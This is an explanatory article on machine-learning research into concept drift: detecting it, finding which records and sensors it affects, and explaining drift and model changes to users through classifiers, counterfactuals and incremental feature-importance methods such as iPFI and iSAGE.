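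To test this, they compared models with and without drift detectors on 11 real or partly real streams. A naive Bayes classifier that restarted on a fixed schedule was more accurate on nine of them than one that restarted whenever DDM raised an alarm. D3 did better, beating the schedule on seven streams when it used a decision tree as its before/after classifier. The type of model mattered more than the detector. Random forests outperformed the single models, and a forest that ignores drift was nearly as accurate as one with built-in detectors. When all the forests had to update on the same schedule, the most accurate on every stream was an ordinary forest retrained from scratch, either on recent data or on all the data so far. All the methods ran with default settings, so tuning might have narrowed some of these gaps.

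The group's earlier work partly answers this. It defines drift as a property of the process that generates the data, and if that process does not change, every time window has the same distribution. So if two windows have different distributions, there is drift, wherever the boundary between them lies. A poor choice of windows can hide drift or misrepresent its size, and a small sample can mislead by chance, but the choice of windows cannot create drift in a stable process. When one-day windows flagged the weekends in L-Town, the pressures really had changed, so the alarm was correct, although it was useless for finding leaks.

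The experiments also concern prediction, which the group treats as a separate goal from monitoring. Even if a forest predicts well without a detector, a water company still needs another way to find out that a pipe is leaking.

Verifying alarms remains a problem. In L-Town the researchers knew when each leak began, but an operator who receives an alarm from a real network has to send someone to look. Tests on real data with artificial changes only partly solve this problem. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle the records before inserting a change so that unknown drift cannot distort the results, but shuffling also removes the seasons and other cycles that made the choice of window so important in L-Town.

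The reply also relies on observations being independent, but pressures measured every 15 minutes are not. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023), also from Hammer's group, discusses how hard it is to define drift in such cases. For example, the temperature of a large water tank may wander slowly around a fixed average. Two consecutive weeks can then look very different although the process hasn't changed, and a test designed for independent records may raise an alarm. The claim that perceived drift can be a product of the window is therefore right for this kind of data.

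### Which records the drift affects

Gower-Winter and colleagues see some use for drift detection, but they want research to move from whether drift occurred to where and how it did. Drift localization addresses the "where" by searching for the records or regions of the data space that drift affects. In quality control, for example, the affected records may describe a new kind of faulty item that someone has to take off the line.

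Hinder and colleagues count a record as affected if knowing its value changes the probabilities of when it arose, that is, if P(T | X = x) differs from P(T). In the example with the values A, B and C, half of all records come from after the change, as do half of those with the value A. The share is 20% for B and 71% for C, so the affected records are all those with the value B or C, including the ones from before the change.

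Under this definition, more data counts as affected than in everyday usage. If a new kind of part appears and makes up 10% of production, the share of every old kind falls by a tenth. The chance that an old kind of part comes from after the change is then about 0.47 instead of 0.5, so by the definition all parts are affected. A test on a small sample would be unlikely to detect such a small difference.

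Most localization methods form groups of similar records and test each group separately. If 14 of the 20 records in a group come from after the change, chance alone would produce 14 or more about 6% of the time. With 140 out of 200, the same share, chance would be practically ruled out. The groups therefore need to be large, but also keep affected and unaffected records apart.

It is difficult to achieve both with images. Some methods group the records without using their times, for instance by repeatedly splitting the data on single variables. A single pixel carries little information about what a picture shows, so these groups mix affected and unaffected pictures. A decision tree trained to predict the time forms better groups, but the pictures used to build it cannot also be used to test it. The remaining pictures are divided among many groups, which leaves few in each.

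### Localization with conformal prediction

Hinder and colleagues' 2026 method tests each picture against all the pictures set aside for testing, and needs no groups. It uses conformal prediction, which converts a classifier's scores into statements with a known error rate by comparing them with the classifier's scores on data it was not trained on.

The program begins by drawing a random sample of the pictures with replacement, so that some appear several times and others, typically a little over a third, not at all. It trains a before/after classifier on the sample. It then takes each left-out picture and considers whether it could come from before the change. To do so, it counts how many of the other left-out pictures that really come from before have a "before" score at least as low. If there are 99 such pictures and only one scores that low, the p-value is

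(1 + 1) / (1 + 99) = 0.02,

which makes "before" implausible. The program does the same for "after" and keeps the smaller of the two p-values. An unaffected picture could come from either period, so neither p-value should be very small. If one is, the picture is probably affected. The program repeats the whole procedure with new random samples, 100 times in the main experiments, and takes the median p-value for each picture. (The shorter conference version by Hinder and colleagues instead computes p-values for the pictures in the training sample.)

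The method uses the left-out pictures only to calibrate a single score, so it needs fewer of them and leaves more for training. It also works with any classifier that produces scores, including neural networks, whereas the local tests need a model that sorts records into groups.

Hinder and colleagues compared the method with four older ones on three image streams, with 500 runs each. One stream used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and another used photographs from the NINCO collection. In both, one class of pictures disappeared, another replaced it and a third stayed the same. There were 60 pictures from each period, and 10 of the 120 were affected. The conformal method with a neural network did best on both streams. With decision trees, it beat the older tree-based test on NINCO but did comparatively poorly on Fashion-MNIST.

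They designed the third stream, Fish-Head, to contain a subtler change. It has ten classes of photographs, including churches, golf balls and tench (a freshwater fish). The tench face one way before the change and the other way afterwards, while everything else stays the same. No method did better than chance with samples as small as in the other two tests, so the researchers used 250 pictures from each period. Tench appeared in 98 of the 500 pictures.

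On this stream the conformal method did best with decision trees. With a neural network it did worse than the older method based on decision trees, though the conference version describes the two as performing similarly. No version of the conformal method was best on all three streams, and a user with unlabelled data would have no direct way to tell which to choose.

Increasing the number of random samples from 100 to 5,000 improved the tree version considerably. Its median ROC-AUC settled at about 0.9, meaning it ranked an affected picture above an unaffected one about nine times out of ten, but it then took far longer to run than the other methods. The neural network version levelled off after about 30 samples.

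The data contained enough information for a better result. Before the tests, a separate neural network had converted each photograph into a list of numbers, and in that form flat boundaries can completely separate the left-facing tench, the right-facing tench and the other pictures. The difficulty is finding those boundaries from a few hundred examples without knowing which pictures are affected. All these comparisons measure only how well a method ranks the pictures, not how many unaffected pictures would end up on an operator's list at a given cut-off.

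## Explaining to users what has changed

A zoo has a webcam on a fox enclosure, and one day the keepers replace the red foxes with gray ones. A drift detector can raise an alarm and give the time of the change, but the user still has to look through the pictures to find out what happened. Two pictures side by side, a red fox and a gray fox in the same pose, would make it obvious. *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a method that produces such pairs automatically.

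### Explaining a classifier to explain the drift

The method reduces explaining drift to explaining a classifier, which many existing techniques can do. Once a detector has found the time of the change, the program trains a before/after classifier to estimate the probability that a record comes from after it. The program uses these probabilities to select the affected records. It groups similar records into clusters, keeping those from before and after the change separate, and picks a typical example from each cluster. Finally, it explains the classifier's output for each example. With the foxes, it could look for the smallest alteration to a picture that makes the classifier switch from "before" to "after". If the species is the best clue to a picture's date, that alteration should turn a red fox into a gray one.

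The justification comes from Bayes' theorem. For any set R of possible records and any period W,

P(X in R | T in W) = P(X in R) / P(T in W) × P(T in W | X in R).

The left side is how common the records in R were during the period, which is what the user wants to know. The fraction on the right depends only on how common these records are overall and how much of the data falls in the period, so all the information about drift is in the last term, which the before/after classifier estimates. In the earlier example with the values A, B and C, the formula gives the probability of C after the change as (0.35 / 0.5) × (0.25 / 0.35) = 0.5, which matches the table.

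This holds for the true probabilities, which a trained classifier only approximates. If the classifier fails to learn the change, an explanation of the classifier will not reveal it. For drift with no clear moment of change, Hinder and colleagues train a model to predict when each data point occurred, and use it to divide the data into regions that each have their own pattern of occurrence over time.

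### What different explanations tell a user

Permutation feature importance measures how much shuffling one variable's values among the records raises a model's error. For a before/after classifier, it ranks the variables by how much they help to tell whether a record came from before or after the change. The method takes little compute, and in a water network, where each variable is a sensor, it gives the operator the name of a sensor. For the webcam, it would rank individual pixels, which would be useless as an explanation.

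Other techniques mark the important parts of a single picture. Hinder and colleagues tried one of these, LIME, on a stream with handwritten vertical lines before the change, horizontal lines after it and crosses throughout. LIME correctly linked the pixels along the vertical midline with "before" and those to the left and right with "after". But such marks don't show how the drift affected the marked part. If LIME highlights a fox, the foxes' fur may have changed colour, or the foxes may have vanished from the enclosure.

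A program can also show the typical examples themselves (prototypes), each with a curve showing how often similar pictures occurred over time. The user would see red foxes disappear as gray ones arrive, but would have to work out which difference between the pictures matters. Hinder and colleagues suggest this as a form of monitoring that takes fairly few resources, with more detailed explanations on request, but they did not include it in their experiments.

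A counterfactual is a minimally altered example that the classifier assigns to the other class. It shows most directly what has changed, but it takes the most computation, and several may fit equally well. With more than two periods, it is also unclear which period the altered example should belong to.

To test counterfactuals, the researchers simulated the webcam with photographs from ImageNet. Dogs, cats, hamsters and wolves appeared throughout, while gray foxes replaced red ones. One neural network converted the photographs into lists of numbers, in which the program computed the counterfactuals, and an image generator turned the results back into pictures. The pictures in each pair differed mainly in fur colour, and the pose hardly changed. However, the generator uses the image's class, which suits a swap of one species for another. Hinder and colleagues doubt that the method would work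 as well for changes that suit the generator less, which might include foxes slowly losing weight.

A simpler test shows how a user could misread a counterfactual. In a stream of handwritten digits, 7 and 8 replaced 1 and 3, while 4 stayed. The program correctly selected only the four digits that appeared or disappeared, and tended to pair 1 with 7 and 3 with 8. Nothing in the stream linked 1 to 7 rather than to 8, so the pairs reflect how alike the digits look. A user shown a red fox next to a gray one could wrongly conclude that the first animal had turned into the second, or that the keepers had swapped the two.

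### Finding the variables that changed

Feature importance is easier to test, because researchers can alter some variables and check whether those rank highest. Hinder and colleagues took streams of 1,000 records from four synthetic and three real datasets. From some moment on, they altered between one and five randomly chosen variables by setting the values to zero, shifting them, adding noise or shuffling them. They trained models to predict each record's time, ranked the variables by importance and computed the ROC-AUC, here the chance that an altered variable ranks above an unaltered one. They repeated this 200 times.

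Large shifts in a single variable were easy to find. When one variable moved by three standard deviations, permutation importance scored about 1.00 with a decision tree, a random forest or a neural network. Altering more variables usually made the task harder. With the neural network, the score was 0.95 when the researchers set one variable to zero and 0.77 when they set five to zero.

The rankings were least reliable for shuffled values. These changes are also the hardest for an operator to spot unaided, because shuffling destroys a variable's relationship to the others but leaves its own distribution unchanged. The neural network scored 0.59 with one shuffled variable and 0.51, practically chance, with five, although a random forest reached 0.84 with one.

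In a second test, the variables influenced one another and time acted directly on only some of them. The rankings were better at finding the variables that time acted on directly, and those that influenced them, than variables that drift reached only through others. This is a weakness if the user wants a complete list of what changed, but it can help someone looking for the source of a fault.

### Locating leaks and faulty sensors

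Explaining drift can help a water company find a leak. In *Localizing Anomalies in Critical Infrastructure using Model-Based Drift Explanations*, Vaquet, Hinder and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to distinguish pressure readings from before and after a change in the simulated L-Town network, then selected the sensor that mattered most to the classification. A leak can affect the pressure throughout a network, but they prove that its effect shrinks exponentially with distance, provided that each point reacts only weakly to its neighbours. The sensor nearest the leak should therefore be the most useful for telling the two periods apart. A faulty sensor should be even easier to identify, because the fault alters only that sensor's readings.

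They compared the classifiers with two simpler methods. One selects the sensor whose average changed most, and the other selects the sensor whose distribution changed most according to a statistical test. The researchers gave all the methods the time of the change in advance. For leaks, they counted the steps through the network between the leak and the selected sensor.

For sensor faults they used the F1 score, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of real faults that a method finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. If a method finds eight of ten faults but makes 12 reports, its recall is 0.8 and its precision is 8/12, or 0.67. The F1 score is

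2 × 0.8 × 0.67 / (0.8 + 0.67) = 0.73.

It is high only if both measures are high. The table also includes an electricity grid with five measuring points, on which the researchers simulated only sensor faults.

| Method | Mean distance to leak (steps) | F1, water network | F1, electricity grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.81 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Largest change in average | 7.68 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
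| Statistical test | 8.03 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Random forest, permutation importance | 5.11 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Extra trees (a variant of random forest), built-in importance | 5.63 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Linear support vector machine | 7.07 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Logistic regression | 9.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The median distance was five steps for every method except random choice, so in a typical case the simple methods did as well as the classifiers. The tree-based classifiers had lower averages because they made fewer large errors. Much of the remaining distance is unavoidable with only 29 sensors for 764 pipes. On average, only about 0.5 sensors were closer to the leak than the one the best method selected.

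The ranking is less helpful beyond the top sensor. An operator might want the three nearest sensors to narrow down the area between them, but the random forest's top three contained 1.32 of these on average, against 1.90 for the statistical test. A likely reason is that neighbouring sensors carry much the same information, so a classifier that already uses one gains little from the others.

Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine did roughly as well as the simple methods on leaks but failed on sensor faults. Vaquet and colleagues suggest that the linear models' results on leaks were weaker because such models cannot learn the more complex relationships between sensors. Linear classifiers also miss changes that leave a sensor's average the same, but this can hardly be the only reason they failed on faults in the water network, where comparing averages alone scored 0.88. The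 importance scores may also have contributed. For linear models, the researchers used the size of each sensor's weight, and a model can spread its weights over many sensors when their readings are strongly correlated.

The grid was harder than the water network for every method except random choice. Each grid node represents one household, while each water network node combines several, which makes its signal much smoother.

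### Explaining a change in the model

In these studies the classifier is only a tool for describing the data. Users of a deployed model may instead want to know what it does differently since its last update. From July 2021 to December 2025, Hammer and Eyke Hüllermeier of LMU Munich led a project on this as part of TRR 318, a research centre on explainability. According to Paderborn University's *TRR 318*, the project studied how to change a model as rarely as accuracy allows, and "how to justify a model change and explain it to the user". TRR 318's *Project C03* adds that the explanations should account for each application's needs.

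In *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance* (2022), the project's early paper on the subject, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues argue that users who already understand a model need to be told only what has changed. They propose waiting until a loss-based detector raises an alarm, then collecting a few hundred new records to estimate how often the old and new models disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the user sees how the importance of each variable has changed. Users can adjust the sensitivity, since too many explanations would overwhelm them and too few could leave out important intermediate steps.

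One of their tests used SAM-kNN on a stream of objects that differ in size, colour and shape. At first the positive class contained the small red objects, and later all medium and large ones. The two rules disagree on 21 of the 27 possible objects, or 78%, and the program also estimated 78%. The importance of size rose from 0.15 to 0.44, that of colour fell from 0.15 to zero, and that of shape stayed at zero.

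These importance scores are accurate, but they omit the direction of a feature's effect, which a user would want to know. Under the first rule an object had to be small to be positive, and under the second it must not be small. From the scores, a user would learn that size matters more than before, but not that its effect has reversed.

### Importance scores that update with every record

Waiting for an alarm delays the explanation, and recomputing every score from scratch after each record would take too long. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, update the scores as the data arrive. For each new record and each variable, the program replaces the variable's value with one from an earlier record and measures how much the model's error rises. The update rule is

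new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (error with replaced value − error with true value).

Suppose α is 0.01 and salary has a score of 0.20 in a model that decides on loans. The model classifies the next applicant correctly, but misclassifies them when the program substitutes another applicant's salary. The error rises from 0 to 1, and the new score is 0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.208. If the substitution had made no difference, the score would have fallen to 0.198. A larger α makes the scores react faster but also makes them more erratic. An α of 0.01 corresponds to a window of about 200 records, and 0.001 to one of about 2,000.

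Fumagalli and colleagues prove that if the model does not change, the expected error of the scores shrinks exponentially as records arrive. If the model changes, an additional error can remain, and its limit depends on how much the model has changed. They also simulated 20,000 loan applications in which the rule switched halfway from age and salary to age and education. The scores for an adaptive random forest followed the switch almost at once, while scores computed at fixed intervals lagged substantially. The replacement values have to come mainly from recent records. When the program drew them evenly from the whole past, a change in the inputs distorted the scores because the program was testing the model on outdated values.

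*iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) presents a related method whose scores add up to roughly the model's total improvement over a constant prediction. The method reveals the variables to the model in random order and records how much the error falls as each one is added. On streams with frequent changes, its mean squared error was 0.038, compared with 0.420 for a method that recomputed the scores over a window of 1,000 records and needed 20 times as many model evaluations.

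Both methods can reveal changes that don't show up in a model's accuracy. In the electricity data, one price variable has no values for roughly the first 20,000 records. The importance scores showed when an adaptive random forest began to use that variable, which a plot of the forest's performance alone would have obscured. This partly addresses the problem that a model can adapt so well that nobody notices the drift.

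### Whether the explanations build understanding

Hinder and colleagues expect drift explanations to help operators choose the right response and laypeople see why a model needs updating. To do this, an explanation has to be true of the world, but each of these techniques describes a model. In a second test from 2022, also with simulated loan applications, the importance of age rose after the change, although its role in the rule stayed the same. Muschalik and colleagues attribute this to imperfectly trained models or to the change in the other variables, and advise caution unless the model is accurate.

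Correlated variables cause a further difficulty, which the iSAGE paper illustrates with the loan data. Applicants who earn more than 75,000 receive no commission, so commission depends on salary. The rule for granting loans used salary and ignored commission, but the model had learned to use both. Commission received a substantial score when the program replaced values without regard to the other variables, but almost none when it chose replacements that fitted the applicant's other data. Both results are correct. The first is useful to an applicant who asks whether the model uses commission, and the second to an analyst who wants to know whether commission adds any information. A user who sees a single bar chart can't tell which of the two it shows.

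A stable explanation can mislead too. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) altered the age and race data in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, without changing the model. The false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group. Importance scores from SHAP, a widely used technique, did not reveal the problem, and age was not among the five most important variables before or after. SHAP explains the model, which had not changed. On consumer spending data, a detector that learns to tell old data from new found drift that barely affected the SHAP scores, but it could not identify which variables had changed. Hammer's group proposes explaining such a detector.

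Hammer also studies the reliability of explanations as a topic of its own. On December 11, 2025, she was due to give a lecture in Dortmund on when people can trust an explanation. In its announcement, RC Trust (2025), a research centre for trustworthy data science, said it was unclear what information explanations provide, why different techniques disagree and how far people can rely on them. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Colloquium with Prof. Barbara Hammer on Explainable AI* listed uniqueness and plausibility among the challenges she would discuss. Both announcements emphasised interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another, and new methods for measuring them. Such methods might help when only the relationship between variables has changed, which is the case where the rankings did worst.

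None of the group's papers discussed here reports an experiment with human users. The iPFI paper calls such experiments "paramount", and the iSAGE paper likewise asks for a rigorous evaluation of how people interact with explanations that keep changing. *Explaining Change in Models and Data with Global Feature Importance and Effects* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) still left human-centred presentation to future work. The experiments therefore measure how well a method recovers a change the researchers already knew about, not whether anyone understands it. In the fox experiment, the same researchers who had swapped the foxes judged that the pictures showed the change.
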